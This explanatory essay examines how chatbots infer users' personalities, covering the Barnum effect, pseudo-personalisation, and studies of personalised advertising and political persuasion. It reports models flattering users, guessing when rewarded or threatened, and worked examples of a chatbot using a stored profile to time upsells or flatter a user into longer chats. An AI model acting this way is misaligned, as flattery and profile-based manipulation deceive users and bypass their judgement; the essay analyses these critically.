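Recent models can avoid committing to one interpretation when the prompt allows it. *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested three commercial models in October 2026 on short texts. In one, a person with a celebrity's name joined a choir. The models had to label the person's occupation, age and country or choose "cannot determine". Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose "cannot determine", but GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's occupation for 17% of the famous names.

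Small changes to the instructions affected how often GPT-5.6 Luna guessed. Its rate of guessing rose to 29% when the prompt promised a bonus for every definite label, and to about 26% when it said that inaccurate annotators would lose their place on the project. Adding one sentence saying that the person might only share a celebrity's name reduced the rate to zero. All three models also guessed gender from names in some cases where they should have declined.

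In another part of the experiment, the models had to rate job applicants' leadership from 1 to 10, even when the profile mentioned only a hobby. Claude gave almost everyone 5, while Gemini's average for applicants with ordinary names was 1.08. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell that Claude used the middle of the scale when evidence was missing and Gemini used the bottom.

Declining to infer personality is probably harder than declining to infer an occupation, because a text may not mention a job at all, but almost any sentence offers some faint clue about character. How often a model declines also depends on the form of the question. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that models answered "unknown" to 34.5% of true-or-false questions but to at most 7.4% of questions with four options, under otherwise identical conditions.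 A developer therefore can't assume that a model answers "not enough evidence" only when that is true, and has to test it on texts known to lack the evidence.

### Two replies to the same question

Suppose the blunt user asks the chatbot, "What does my writing say about me?" Their long, warm message was a farewell note to a colleague called Marta. Here is an invented example of a bad reply:

> You come across as direct and efficient. You seem to set high standards for yourself, and perhaps you get impatient when others can't keep up. But your note to Marta shows a caring side that you may not let everyone see. You probably show affection more through actions than words.

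The reply hedges with "seem", "perhaps", "may" and "probably", but every sentence supports the same portrait. The note to Marta is evidence against a cold character, but the reply treats it as proof of a hidden warm one. The last sentence contradicts the note, since the user expressed affection in words for several paragraphs. The reply does not quote any of the blunt messages or mention the deadline, and much of it would fit almost anyone.

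A better reply might look like this:

> Most of your messages to me are short instructions, like "Too long. Cut it," but the farewell note you wrote for Marta was long and warm. You may have been in a hurry, since you mentioned a noon deadline. You also asked twice whether a phrase sounded natural, so English may not be your first language and short sentences may be easier. Or you may be blunt with people in general, though the note to Marta makes that less likely. If you write the same way to colleagues when you have plenty of time, that would suggest a habit. I've only seen how you write to a chatbot, which isn't enough to describe your personality. Do any of these explanations fit?

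This reply starts with facts anyone could check and gives a reason for each explanation. It lists the best-supported explanation first and includes the evidence against the weakest. It gives no probabilities, because a figure such as 69% would look like a measurement when the priors behind it are guesses. It ends with an open question so the user can name a cause that isn't on the list.

### Would people want this?

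Presenting several interpretations makes a reply better, but also longer and less conclusive, and someone who asks a question usually wants an answer. Yuan and colleagues accept that a coherent account and a clear next step can be comforting, and that providing them may conflict with caution. A system can still say which interpretation is most likely. After the warm message, for example, it can say that time pressure is the best explanation. If the user then mentions that the deadline has passed and writes at length from then on, the system can drop the other explanations.

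A system can also act without choosing an interpretation. Short, plain answers suit a user who is in a hurry, one who is reading in a second language, and one who dislikes small talk, so the system can set the length of its next answer without inferring which of these describes the user.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that people find alternatives useful. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) argues that people who ask open-ended questions need to know what an answer assumes and what else the system could have said. In *PleaSQLarify* (2026), people explored different readings of ambiguous database questions. They rated the tool 5.92 out of 7 on average for helping them recognise and explore the readings, and four said they hadn't noticed the ambiguity until they saw the alternatives.

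None of these studies showed people rival explanations of their own character, which is more personal than a database query. Yuan and colleagues and Fong and colleagues both analysed what models wrote, not how it affected readers. Studies that show people what a system has inferred about them mostly test their reactions to a single guess. A direct test would give some users one interpretation and others three, then measure whether those given three saw themselves more accurately or just trusted the system more.

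Long lists of interpretations would probably defeat the purpose. Two or three are enough for most messages. *PleaSQLarify* groups similar interpretations so that users don't have to compare every one. A system can also leave out any interpretation that would not change what the user thinks or what the system does next.

Even a short list of interpretations can fail to offer real alternatives. The system may favour one and add two weak ones for show, or it may offer only compliments, such as "You're principled, you're careful, or you care about your colleagues." Flattery is a real concern because Fong and colleagues found that models' explanations tended to reflect well on the user, and more so as the conversation went on. Developers could test for token alternatives by changing the evidence. If the note to Marta had been curt, for example, low agreeableness should move up the list. If the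 same explanation comes first whatever the user wrote, the others are not real alternatives.

The order of the explanations may matter even when the list is fair. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) describes an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman in which people estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. Those who first saw the number 65 gave higher estimates than those who first saw 10. The first explanation on a list may not have the same effect, since it is not a number. If it does, shuffling the list would spread the effect across the explanations but hide which one has the most support. Asking what the user thinks before showing any explanations avoids that trade-off.

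A list can also do harm by including an unlikely interpretation. If a chatbot tells a tired student that their short messages could reflect a busy week, a cold or depression, the student may remember only the last. Listing other possibilities does little to soften a sensitive guess that the user didn't ask for. A system that detects signs of danger has to respond to them, but it can ask how the student is without offering a diagnosis.

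Often a system should not interpret the user's personality at all. The office worker asked for help with a polite refusal, and a good answer needs the rule, the manager's request and the right tone, but not a judgment about whether the worker is conscientious, anxious or fond of rules. A system that doesn't make that judgment also has no such inference to store.

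## Personalisation that only seems personal

The blunt user might well call the bad reply accurate, because nearly everyone sets high standards for something and has a caring side that some people never see. The reply is an example of pseudo-personalisation, which is output that seems fitted to one person but either would fit most people or rests on a stereotype.

Personalisation that only seems personal has three sources. A system can say things that are true of nearly everyone, such as that the office worker sometimes doubts her decisions. It can describe a group instead of a person, for instance by assuming that anyone who defends a sign-off rule must dislike change. Or it can repeat what the user wrote as if it were an insight. The worker writes that she has redone her notes three times, and the system tells her that she finds it hard to let work go. The repetition is hard to notice because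 the statement is based on something she wrote.

### One description for 39 students

*The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) describes the classic demonstration. Bertram Forer, a psychologist in Los Angeles, had 39 students in his introductory class fill in a questionnaire about the hobbies, reading and ambitions of their ideal person. A week later each student received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches were identical, and most of the 13 statements came from a newsstand astrology book. They included "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" and a statement that the reader was sociable at some times and reserved at others.

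Before learning this, the students rated the sketch from 0 to 5 for how well it revealed their basic characteristics. The average was 4.26, and only five students gave it less than 4. They gave the questionnaire an average of 4.31 as a way of revealing personality, although Forer had not used their answers. One student accepted only five of the 13 statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4.

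Of the 39 students, 38 agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves, so that statement hardly distinguishes one student from another. Only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic. That statement would be more informative about a person, but a writer who wants everyone to agree would leave it out.

Forer saw the result as gullibility. In a review of later research, *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, Dickson and Kelly (1985) object that people accept many of these statements because they are true. People make the mistake afterwards, when they take a true statement as proof that the test, or the person who interpreted it, has revealed something specific to them.

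Psychologists call this the Barnum effect, after the circus owner P. T. Barnum, who tried to have a little something for everybody. It still works on students. In *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (2024), 2,269 psychology undergraduates took a fake online test. About 85% rated its effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% were willing to use it in their future work as psychologists.

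### What makes the effect stronger

In most of the studies that Dickson and Kelly review, people rated a description as more accurate when the researchers told them it was written for them rather than true of people generally. They also rated favourable descriptions as more accurate than unfavourable ones. The status of the person giving the feedback mattered mainly when the feedback was negative, and it made little difference whether a computer or a human seemed to have scored the test.

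A chatbot's description of a user meets both of the main conditions. It is addressed to one person, and it is usually kind.

The wording of the question put to users also affects how they rate a description. In a 1984 experiment, Harris and Greene gave students three kinds of feedback: their real results from a personality inventory, the opposite of those results, and a Barnum text. The students rated the Barnum text as the most accurate but the least individual. A developer who asks users only "Is this accurate?" may therefore choose vague text over a correct and specific description. Dickson and Kelly describe a similar problem for clinicians, whose clients may praise them more for general statements than for precise ones.

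People are much better at rejecting specific mistakes. Dickson and Kelly's example is "You have two eyes, one brown and one grey", which few readers would accept. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found something similar with donation appeals. Appeals written for a demographic group other than the reader's did worse than generic ones in both of its studies, while correctly matched appeals beat generic ones in only one. A system is therefore less likely to draw complaints if it stays vague than if it guesses at a detail.

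### Sham predictions from an AI

*Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people believe an AI that has no real information about them. The 238 participants filled in sham astrology and personality assessments and played an investment game. They then read made-up predictions about their future as investors, supposedly from an AI, astrology and personality psychology. Half received favourable predictions and half unfavourable ones.

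Women with a bachelor's degree, the study's reference group, gave the favourable AI predictions an estimated validity rating of 5.10 on a seven-point scale. Ratings for personalisation were 0.23 points higher. Predictions from astrology were rated 0.66 points less valid than the AI's, and those from personality psychology were rated about the same. Unfavourable predictions were rated 1.19 points lower than favourable ones, which would put the AI's just below the middle of the scale. People with a more analytical style of thinking were not clearly less inclined to believe the predictions.

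People who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI's. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign of superstition about AI, but the same people rated all three sources, so anyone who rates everything highly would produce the same pattern. The experiment shows that people will accept an empty prediction, but it included no genuine AI predictions, so it can't show whether they like an empty one as much as a well-founded one.

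### Stereotypes and invented details

Chatbots often know too little about their users to support what they write. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people. The paper's opening example is a software engineer who went rock climbing and whose cat knocked over a coffee. The models then wrote a dating profile, chose a birthday gift, described the person's apartment and did three other tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 sorted the resulting 143,616 claims by how well the three facts supported them, and a human annotator agreed with about 90% of its labels in a sample of 400.

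On average, 26% of claims restated what the person had said, and about a third were reasonable one-step inferences. About 10% rested on a stereotype and 31% had no basis. The share of unsupported claims, which combines these last two groups, ranged from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B. All 12 models are older than the leading models of December 2026.

These rates depend heavily on the task. The unsupported share averaged 59% for the apartment description, which nobody could write from three facts about the owner without inventing something, and 27% for the gift. A user who asks for a description of their home may expect some invention, but it becomes a problem if the system saves "lives in a modern minimalist apartment" as a fact.

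Models also made more unsupported claims about people who fitted a familiar type, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga, than about people who did not, such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting (45% against 37%). Models seem to fill in missing details from stereotypes, much as Llama 3.3 70B assumed that users with technical interests were men. Some of these guesses will be right, and the user may then credit the system with insight.

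Asking a model to check its own claims is not a reliable way to compare models. Qwen3-8B labelled 13% of its claims unsupported, while the separate judge labelled 49% unsupported. Sun and colleagues found that models that labelled fewer of their claims unsupported tended to make more unsupported claims, though with only 12 models this could be chance.

### The average person's profile

A system can also score well on a numerical test while knowing nothing about the user. In this invented example, the "backwards guess" comes from a system that is wrong about every trait on which the user differs from the average:

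| Trait | Average person | User | User minus average | Backwards guess | Guess minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.9 | 3.5 | -0.4 | 4.1 | +0.2 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.7 | 4.1 | +0.4 | 3.5 | -0.2 |
| Extraversion | 3.2 | 3.0 | -0.2 | 3.3 | +0.1 |
| Agreeableness | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Neuroticism | 2.7 | 3.1 | +0.4 | 2.5 | -0.2 |

If a system gave every user the average person's scores, its output would correlate at about 0.77 with this user's profile across the five traits, because most people, including this user, score higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism. Even the backwards guess correlates at 0.58.

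The correction is to subtract the average person's scores from both profiles before comparing them. A system that always outputs the average then has five zeros, which don't correlate with anything, and the backwards guess correlates at -1. A stricter version subtracts the average for people of the user's age, job and country, so that reproducing a stereotype doesn't improve a system's score either.

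The problem arises only when a study compares all of one person's scores, as the study of the chatbot Day did with value profiles, and not when it compares many people on one trait.

This problem probably also affects *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and Marshall, 2026). In that study, OpenAI's o1 read 90 days of work chats and meeting transcripts from each of 20 employees and filled in a 92-item questionnaire about how that person communicates. Within one person, the model's ranking of six broad styles correlated at about 0.72 with the person's own ranking. Between people, the correlations for individual styles ranged from -0.03 to 0.48. Most employees presumably consider themselves more precise than aggressive, so a model could get that order right without reading any of their messages.

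The researchers checked whether people's habits in using the rating scale explained the agreement. They standardised each person's ratings and found the same correlations to three decimal places. But standardising only shifts and rescales all of a person's scores together, which never changes a correlation, so this check could not have revealed a problem. They could have detected one by subtracting the average employee's score for each style.

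Some of the agreement came from a default rating. When the model found no examples of a behaviour, such as snapping at people, the software gave the lowest rating. Most people rate themselves low on anger at work, so the default often matched their own ratings, and one employee called the result "very reflective of me".

### Why feeling accurate is weak evidence

In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, participants also rated how accurate their results felt. Each person saw two scores for every trait, one from the chats and one from the questionnaire. The average rating was about 4 out of 5 on every trait for both methods, and no difference between the methods was statistically significant.

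However, the two sets of scores often disagreed. They correlated at only 0.38 to 0.58, and average scores for agreeableness and extraversion differed significantly between the methods. With correlations in that range, a person's two scores typically differ by about one standard deviation, even after correcting for differences in average and spread. Scores that far apart can't both be right, yet participants were about equally satisfied with each.

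The ratings may reflect the person giving them as much as the profile. Participants who found the questionnaire accurate also tended to find the chat accurate. The study's conclusion that people find assessment by conversation acceptable is fair, but to test whether participants could recognise an accurate profile, the researchers would have needed to show them false ones too. Forer's sketch, which contained no information about anyone, got a slightly higher average rating on a scale with the same maximum.

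Agreement that grows after someone reads a profile is no better evidence that the profile is accurate. In the study of workplace communication, employees changed their self-ratings towards the model's score in about 18% of their reviews. Shang and colleagues think many of these changes corrected mistakes, and some employees did recall incidents they had forgotten. But people also shift their self-ratings towards descriptions that aren't based on any evidence about them. Dickson and Kelly cite a 1974 experiment in which people read an astrological profile and then filled in a personality questionnaire. Those whose profile called them dominant rated themselves as more dominant.

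### Messages written for a personality

A model with correct information about someone's traits may still not write anything better for them. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026) asked 90 adults to recall five moments from the past week and describe each in detail, including their mood, location and the weather. GPT-4o then wrote short messages encouraging them to exercise at those moments. The researchers used four methods to generate the messages, from a simple prompt to fine-tuning, each with and without the person's Big Five scores.

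Including the scores made no detectable difference to any of 17 ratings, among them how personally relevant and how generic a message seemed. These ratings suggest that participants couldn't tell which messages used their traits, though nobody asked them to guess. One likely reason is that every message already drew on the person's situation. If someone is tired and it is raining, a suggestion to stretch indoors fits whether or not they are an extravert.

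A second result looks more favourable to personalisation. The model could skip messages, so the share of messages that used personality scores varied from 40% to 57% between participants. People with a higher share rated their messages as more personal, appropriate and professional. Ratings in the highest quarter were roughly 0.4 points above those in the lowest, on a seven-point scale. Hofer and colleagues suggest that the benefit builds up through repeated exposure.

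That is possible, but the evidence is thin. Participants received about 26 messages each, and the number personalised ranged only from about 10 to 15. Nobody assigned these shares at random, and people judged the messages in retrospect instead of receiving them over weeks. The study measured opinions of the messages, not exercise, so it can't show whether anyone benefited.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 992 people to discuss relationships with one of three versions of a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered earlier sessions, another had a summary of a long survey the person had filled in, and the third had no information from before the conversation. Changes in how close people felt to the chatbot, and in how competent and useful they found it, came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation, though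 personalisation did affect how people shared information and sought advice. A user's growing sense that a chatbot understands them is therefore poor evidence that it has learned anything about them.

### Tests for real personalisation

The most useful test is to swap profiles. A developer shows users their own profile beside another one, without labels, and asks which is theirs. The choice of the other profile decides what the test can detect:

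| Shown beside the user's profile | What the profile may consist of if users can't tell them apart |
|---|---|
| A generic description | Statements true of nearly everyone |
| The profile of a stranger with the same job, age and country | A stereotype of the group |

Both profiles should leave out quotations, names and recent events, or users will choose correctly just by recognising their own words. The developer can check whether a profile only repeats what the user wrote by comparing it with a plain summary of that writing and looking for anything the profile adds. The developer then needs to check any additions against other evidence, since they could be invented.

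If 40 users each choose between two profiles, guessing would produce about 20 correct choices, and 26 or more only about 4% of the time. A poor result is harder to interpret, because people are imperfect judges of themselves. In one experiment that Dickson and Kelly describe, second-year students could not reliably tell their real test profile from its exact opposite, though older students could. A developer should therefore also compare the profile with questionnaire scores, after subtracting the average.

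Developers can make the same swap inside the system by giving a model the wrong person's profile and seeing whether its answers change. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy, uses this design with 3,298 test cases. Each model is tested with no profile, with a matching profile and with a mismatched one. The study varies the earlier conversation separately, so that the effect of a long chat is not mistaken for an effect of the profile. If matching and mismatched profiles change the answers equally, the model is responding to the presence of a profile rather than its contents.

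Comparing a personalised reply with a generic one shows whether the profile improves anything. Shang and colleagues did this with ten workplace scenarios per employee. Without knowing which was which, employees ranked the reply based on the model's profile first in 42.5% of cases, a generic reply in 32.5%, and a reply based on their own questionnaire answers in 25%. This is better evidence than asking employees how accurate a profile feels, because they could prefer the generic reply. But only the profile-based reply also drew on excerpts from the employee's real conversations. Its advantage may come from copying how they write, which is useful for drafting messages but doesn't show that the profile's scores were right.

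Users can run rougher versions themselves. They can show the description to a few friends and ask each how well it fits them. They can also ask a chatbot the same question in a temporary chat that uses no memories, and see how much of the answer stays the same.

A user can also ask, "What would I have had to write for you to describe me differently?" If a chatbot has called the office worker careful, a useful answer is that it would not have done so if she had offered to skip the sign-off herself. An answer about her "overall tone" gives her nothing to check. Since a model can make up a plausible reason afterwards, she can test the answer by changing her message as it suggests and asking for a new description in a fresh chat. If the chatbot still calls her careful, the description did not depend on that evidence.

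### When generic warmth helps

A generic reply can still be good. "Most people find it hard to say no to a manager" may reassure the office worker because it is true of most people, and it doesn't imply that the system knows her. In the five-day experiment, people whose chatbot remembered nothing also came to see it differently with repeated use, so a system can seem useful or friendly without a profile of the user.

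A warm remark misleads when the system presents it as something it has discovered about the user. "You find it harder than most to say no" sounds just as kind, but it compares the worker with other people, and one message gives no basis for that comparison. If she believes it, she may trust the system's next claim more, as Forer's students trusted a questionnaire that had revealed nothing about them. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) warns of an AI assistant whose praise for a physician's choices sways a medical decision. Flattering labels such as inflated developmental stages carry the same risk, as do fluent explanations like those that helped convince people in the study of Day that AI understands values.

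## From profiling to manipulation

Doctors, teachers and salespeople choose words to suit the person they are talking to, and a system can use a profile to do the same. This can help people decide for themselves or manipulate them, and the same sentence stored in a profile can serve either purpose.

### Where adapting ends

Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement, often by secretly exploiting their weaknesses. Philosophers disagree about which part of that description matters most, and each of the main accounts has cases it doesn't handle well.

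Manipulators can bypass a person's reason, for instance by making them panic just before they choose. They can also work through it, for instance by offering five true facts and withholding a sixth. One account holds that manipulation always bypasses reason, moving people by something other than considerations they can weigh. This account leaves out the second kind, because the five facts are considerations the person can weigh.

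Another account defines manipulation by its secrecy, because a manipulator usually depends on the target not noticing. This explains why people feel cheated when they find out, but it doesn't account for guilt trips, which can work on people who recognise them.

Some philosophers say that manipulation is wrong because it exploits a weakness, such as fear, loneliness or a craving. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, give the example of casino adverts aimed at people whose traits are associated with pathological gambling. They also point out that the same technique could steer people with early signs of depression towards professional help, so a message can respond to a weakness without exploiting it.

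Others ask whose interest the influence serves. This test distinguishes a friend from a swindler, but honest salespeople also profit from what they recommend, and people sometimes manipulate a friend for the friend's own good.

No single feature settles the matter, but the clear cases tend to have several of them. Suppose a chatbot has stored that the office worker ranks security highly, gets anxious about mistakes and likes approval. It could use this in at least four ways:

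| What the chatbot does | Gets round her reasoning? | Hidden? | Exploits a weakness? | Serves someone else at her expense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains her contract in short, plain sentences | No | No | No | No |
| Recommends a password manager because it keeps her team's files safe | Not if this is true and relevant | Perhaps | No | Depends how it chose the product |
| Offers a paid proofreading plan at 11 p.m., after her third rewrite | Largely | Yes | Yes, her anxiety | Probably |
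| Tells her as she is leaving that few people have her integrity, and asks what else her manager gets wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes, her wish for approval | Yes, if the company gains from longer chats |

Even simpler wording can mislead if it leaves out the cancellation fee. The password manager is the hardest case, because the same words could be advice or a sales trick. If the system compared several products and then explained its choice in terms she cares about, it gave her a true and relevant reason. But if it recommended the product because an advertiser paid, and then searched her values for a way to sell it, her values played no part in the choice.

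The proofreading offer may suit her, but its timing makes that hard for her to judge. Flattery is harder to recognise because she buys nothing she could later regret, though she does lose an evening and perhaps some of her willingness to see the manager's side.

A rough check for manipulation is to imagine the chatbot telling the user its method. Almost nobody would mind hearing "I used short sentences because you do", but "I waited until you were worried" would probably end a sale. The check depends on whether the user would object to the method rather than whether it would still work, because in experiments people are often still influenced by a message after learning how it was produced.

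### Adverts matched to a Facebook like

The best-known field evidence that psychological profiles make persuasion more effective comes from three Facebook campaigns by Matz and colleagues. Advertisers could not select people by personality, so the researchers selected people who had liked pages popular with extraverts, such as "Making People Laugh", or with introverts, such as "Stargate". They showed women in both audiences adverts for a British beauty retailer, some designed for extraverts and some for introverts.

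This campaign reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases. About 15 in 100,000 people bought something when the advert matched the audience, compared with about 10 in 100,000 when it did not. Each purchase cost roughly £8 in advertising with a match and £13 without. Matching had no effect on clicks, even though an effect should have been easier to detect with 10,346 of them.

A second campaign, for a crossword app, matched adverts to people's openness. People were 1.31 times as likely to install the app after a matching advert, an effect that came mainly from the audience low in openness. The third campaign promoted a puzzle game to an audience that was introverted on average. The company's usual advert began "Ready? FIRE!", and one about winding down after a hard day led to about 15% more installs.

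The main criticism is that these were not properly randomised experiments. Facebook's delivery system selected which members of each audience saw each advert, and it favours people who are predicted to respond. The people who saw matching and mismatching adverts may therefore have differed from the start. People who like "Stargate" also differ from others in more than extraversion, and an advert could suit them because of one of those other differences.

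The first two campaigns also compared matching adverts only with mismatching ones, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from good matches and how much from bad ones. The third included an ordinary advert but had no extraverted audience, so its calmer advert may have worked better for everyone. The researchers offer additional evidence that this isn't the whole explanation.

### Adverts written by a model

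Writing a separate advert for every personality used to require a copywriter. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3 and ChatGPT instead, with prompts that did little more than name or describe a trait. Across seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total, they tested 33 effects of matching a message to the reader's traits. Thirty were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Matching to openness and extraversion worked fairly reliably, but matching to agreeableness did not.

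In one of the studies, the researchers told some participants that an AI had written the adverts for particular personalities. The disclosure did not noticeably weaken the effect.

Most of the studies asked people to compare messages or rate several in turn, which makes differences stand out. In a preregistered study, 320 people saw only one message on each subject. They still rated matching messages as more effective, but matching did not significantly change how much they said they would pay for a phone or donate to a politician.

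In the last study, ChatGPT wrote adverts for each of 297 people, based on the trait where they differed most from the average. Those who first saw a personalised advert for a weekend in Rome were willing to spend $117 more than those who first saw a generic one, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about twice that amount. The difference was not significant when the adverts were for trainers.

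The personality scores in that study came from questionnaires that participants had filled in months earlier. Those scores correlated at 0.88 on average with scores from a retest, so the system had far more accurate information about participants' traits than it could have inferred from ordinary chat.

### Changing political opinions

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested whether personalised messages change opinions. GPT-4 wrote 200-word messages on four political issues. Some used the reader's real details, such as age, gender and party, some used false details and some used none. Compared with a control group, messages with no personal details moved opinion by 6.20 percentage points, those with correct details by 4.83 and those with false details by 3.12. Among the three types, only the difference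 between messages with no details and those with false details was statistically significant. Giving the model more details about the reader did not make the messages measurably more persuasive.

One possible explanation is that GPT-4 reduced each group to a stereotype and put readers off. In a published response, Teeny and Matz argued that the messages were barely personalised and that demographic details are a poor substitute for psychological ones. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, accept the first point but reply to the second that demographic details strongly shape political attitudes and are what campaigns have. That is a fair reply about campaigns, but a chatbot may have psychological information that a campaign lacks.

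The two sides also rely on different measures. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, for example, found that people rated political adverts as more persuasive when the adverts suited their level of openness. But a message can strike someone as persuasive without changing their mind. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) studied attitude change on controversial American issues and found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

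Live debate gave personalisation more opportunity to work. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate questions such as school uniforms with another person or with GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants moved closer to its side were 81% higher than when they debated a human who lacked it. The same information did not detectably help human opponents.

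The 81% includes the difference between GPT-4 and a human as well as the effect of personal data, though many accounts treat it as the effect of the data alone. Isolating that effect requires comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it. The original article called this difference significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) report a calculation error in *Author Correction*. The corrected estimate is 49% higher odds, with a range from 3% lower to 128% higher, so the experiment does not establish that the data helped.

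The largest study found that they help a little. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Some models had the user's initial opinion and reasons, and some also had demographic and political details. These were the gains from personalisation and from other changes:

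| Change | Extra movement of opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a written message | 2.94 |

No method of personalisation increased persuasion by more than one point. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. A model can therefore manipulate people without knowing anything about them, by giving them a large amount of evidence, some of it false.

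### Results from 2026

Newer experiments suggest that personalised content matters more than personalised style. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three anonymised drug-company stocks, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The AI recommended one of the six possible rankings, assigned in advance regardless of what the participant thought. For some participants, it matched its manner of speaking to their personality, and for some, it framed the arguments around their values and circumstances. The recommendation and the evidence stayed the same.

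Personalising the AI's manner had no reliable effect on rankings. Personalising how it framed its arguments raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35% to 59%, or from about 42 to 71 people out of 120. They did not rate the AI as more correct, trustworthy or likeable. They noticed the personalisation and felt more influenced, so being aware of it did not protect them.

This effect is much larger than those in the political studies. People had no settled preference among the anonymous stocks, and each ranking was defensible, so a change of emphasis could change their choice. The result comes from a single task and needs replication, but Rahman and colleagues report that more than 200 million people ask generative AI for financial advice every month. Since June 2026, ChatGPT has also been able to save "financial memories" for use in its answers.

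It is also hard to say whether this result counts as manipulation. Participants recognised the influence, and the arguments used real evidence, so under accounts based on secrecy or on bypassing reason, it would probably not be manipulation. But the AI argued for a ranking that nobody had chosen with the participant's interest in mind. It used participants' values to support a conclusion that did not come from those values, as in the sponsored version of the password manager example.

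Style also had limited effects in experiments on charitable giving. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports that a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations.

Matching can also fail because it distorts the message. In *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) had GPT-4 write Chinese adverts for smartwatches and flu vaccines. At first, matching worked for only one of four combinations of trait and topic. The smartwatch advert for people high in openness praised the watch as a work of art and said little about its functions. When the prompt fixed the main selling points and let only the style vary, matching worked for several traits and topics.

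Whatever their personality, readers generally preferred a down-to-earth message about vaccines and a sociable one about music festivals. For vaccines, this shared preference was stronger than the only matching effect in the first experiment. An advertiser might therefore gain more from finding one style that suits the product than from profiling each customer.

### What wrong guesses do to the gain

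Most of these experiments used questionnaires or facts that people had supplied. A chatbot that infers traits from text will often send the wrong message. Suppose that, compared with a generic message, a right match adds b to the effect and a wrong match takes away b. If the system places a share p of people correctly, the average gain is

pb - (1 - p)b = (2p - 1)b

Inferences from ordinary task chats with GPT-4 placed about 54% of people on the correct side of the average, which would leave 8% of the gain. When the chatbot asked its own questions, the figure was about 65%, which would leave 30%. On these assumptions, the extra $117 for the weekend in Rome would shrink to about $9 in the first case and $35 in the second.

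The result depends heavily on the cost of a wrong match:

| People placed correctly | Wrong match costs nothing | Wrong match costs b | Wrong match costs 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 54% of b | 8% of b | -38% of b |
| 65% | 65% of b | 30% of b | -5% of b |

If 54% of matches are right, personalisation does more harm than good when a wrong match loses more than about 1.17 times what a right one gains. There is some evidence that the loss from a wrong match is large. Mismatched donation appeals did worse than generic ones in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, and in the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, even correctly targeted messages scored below the generic one. Taken at face value, their figures imply that a campaign with 54% of its targeting right would move opinion by about 4.0 points, compared with 6.2 if it sent everyone the generic message.

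The formula also assumes that a match matters equally to everyone. An advert for a party may appeal to a strong extravert and make little difference to someone near the average. If the effect is proportional to a person's distance from the average, and both the guesses and the true scores are normally distributed, the share of the gain that remains equals r, the correlation between them. That share would be 12% for task chats and 44% when the chatbot asks the questions. These figures are higher than the formula's because most errors involve people near the average, on whom a wrong message has little effect.

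A sender can also personalise messages only for the 10% of people with the highest predicted scores and send everyone else the generic message. At the 58% accuracy calculated earlier for such a group, the sender keeps 16% of the gain within that group.

The discount does not apply to every published result. The Facebook campaigns guessed personality from a single like, so their gap between matching and mismatching adverts already reflects many wrong guesses. Better guesses might have produced a larger gap.

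Finally, the formula describes a message sent once. In a conversation, a chatbot can see that an argument has failed and try another.

### Influence without a trait score

The simplest way to tailor a message to someone is to agree with what they have already said. The office worker wrote that the sign-off rule "is there for a reason", so a chatbot can appeal to her by praising people who respect rules, without needing her conformity score. It could then use her words to sell her the premium plan by saying that someone so responsible would want it.

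However, appeals to values do not always persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues tested prompts based on eight persuasion strategies, including moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's values. Moral reframing did significantly worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Agreement may do more to make a user receptive to later advice, though the experiment did not test this.

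A chatbot that isn't selling anything can still do harm by agreeing with users. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments in which advice that flattered users made them less inclined to be considerate in conflicts with others. Flattery is a form of tailoring because the best compliment depends on how someone wants to see themselves. A chatbot can praise one user's independence and another's loyalty, using only what each has said.

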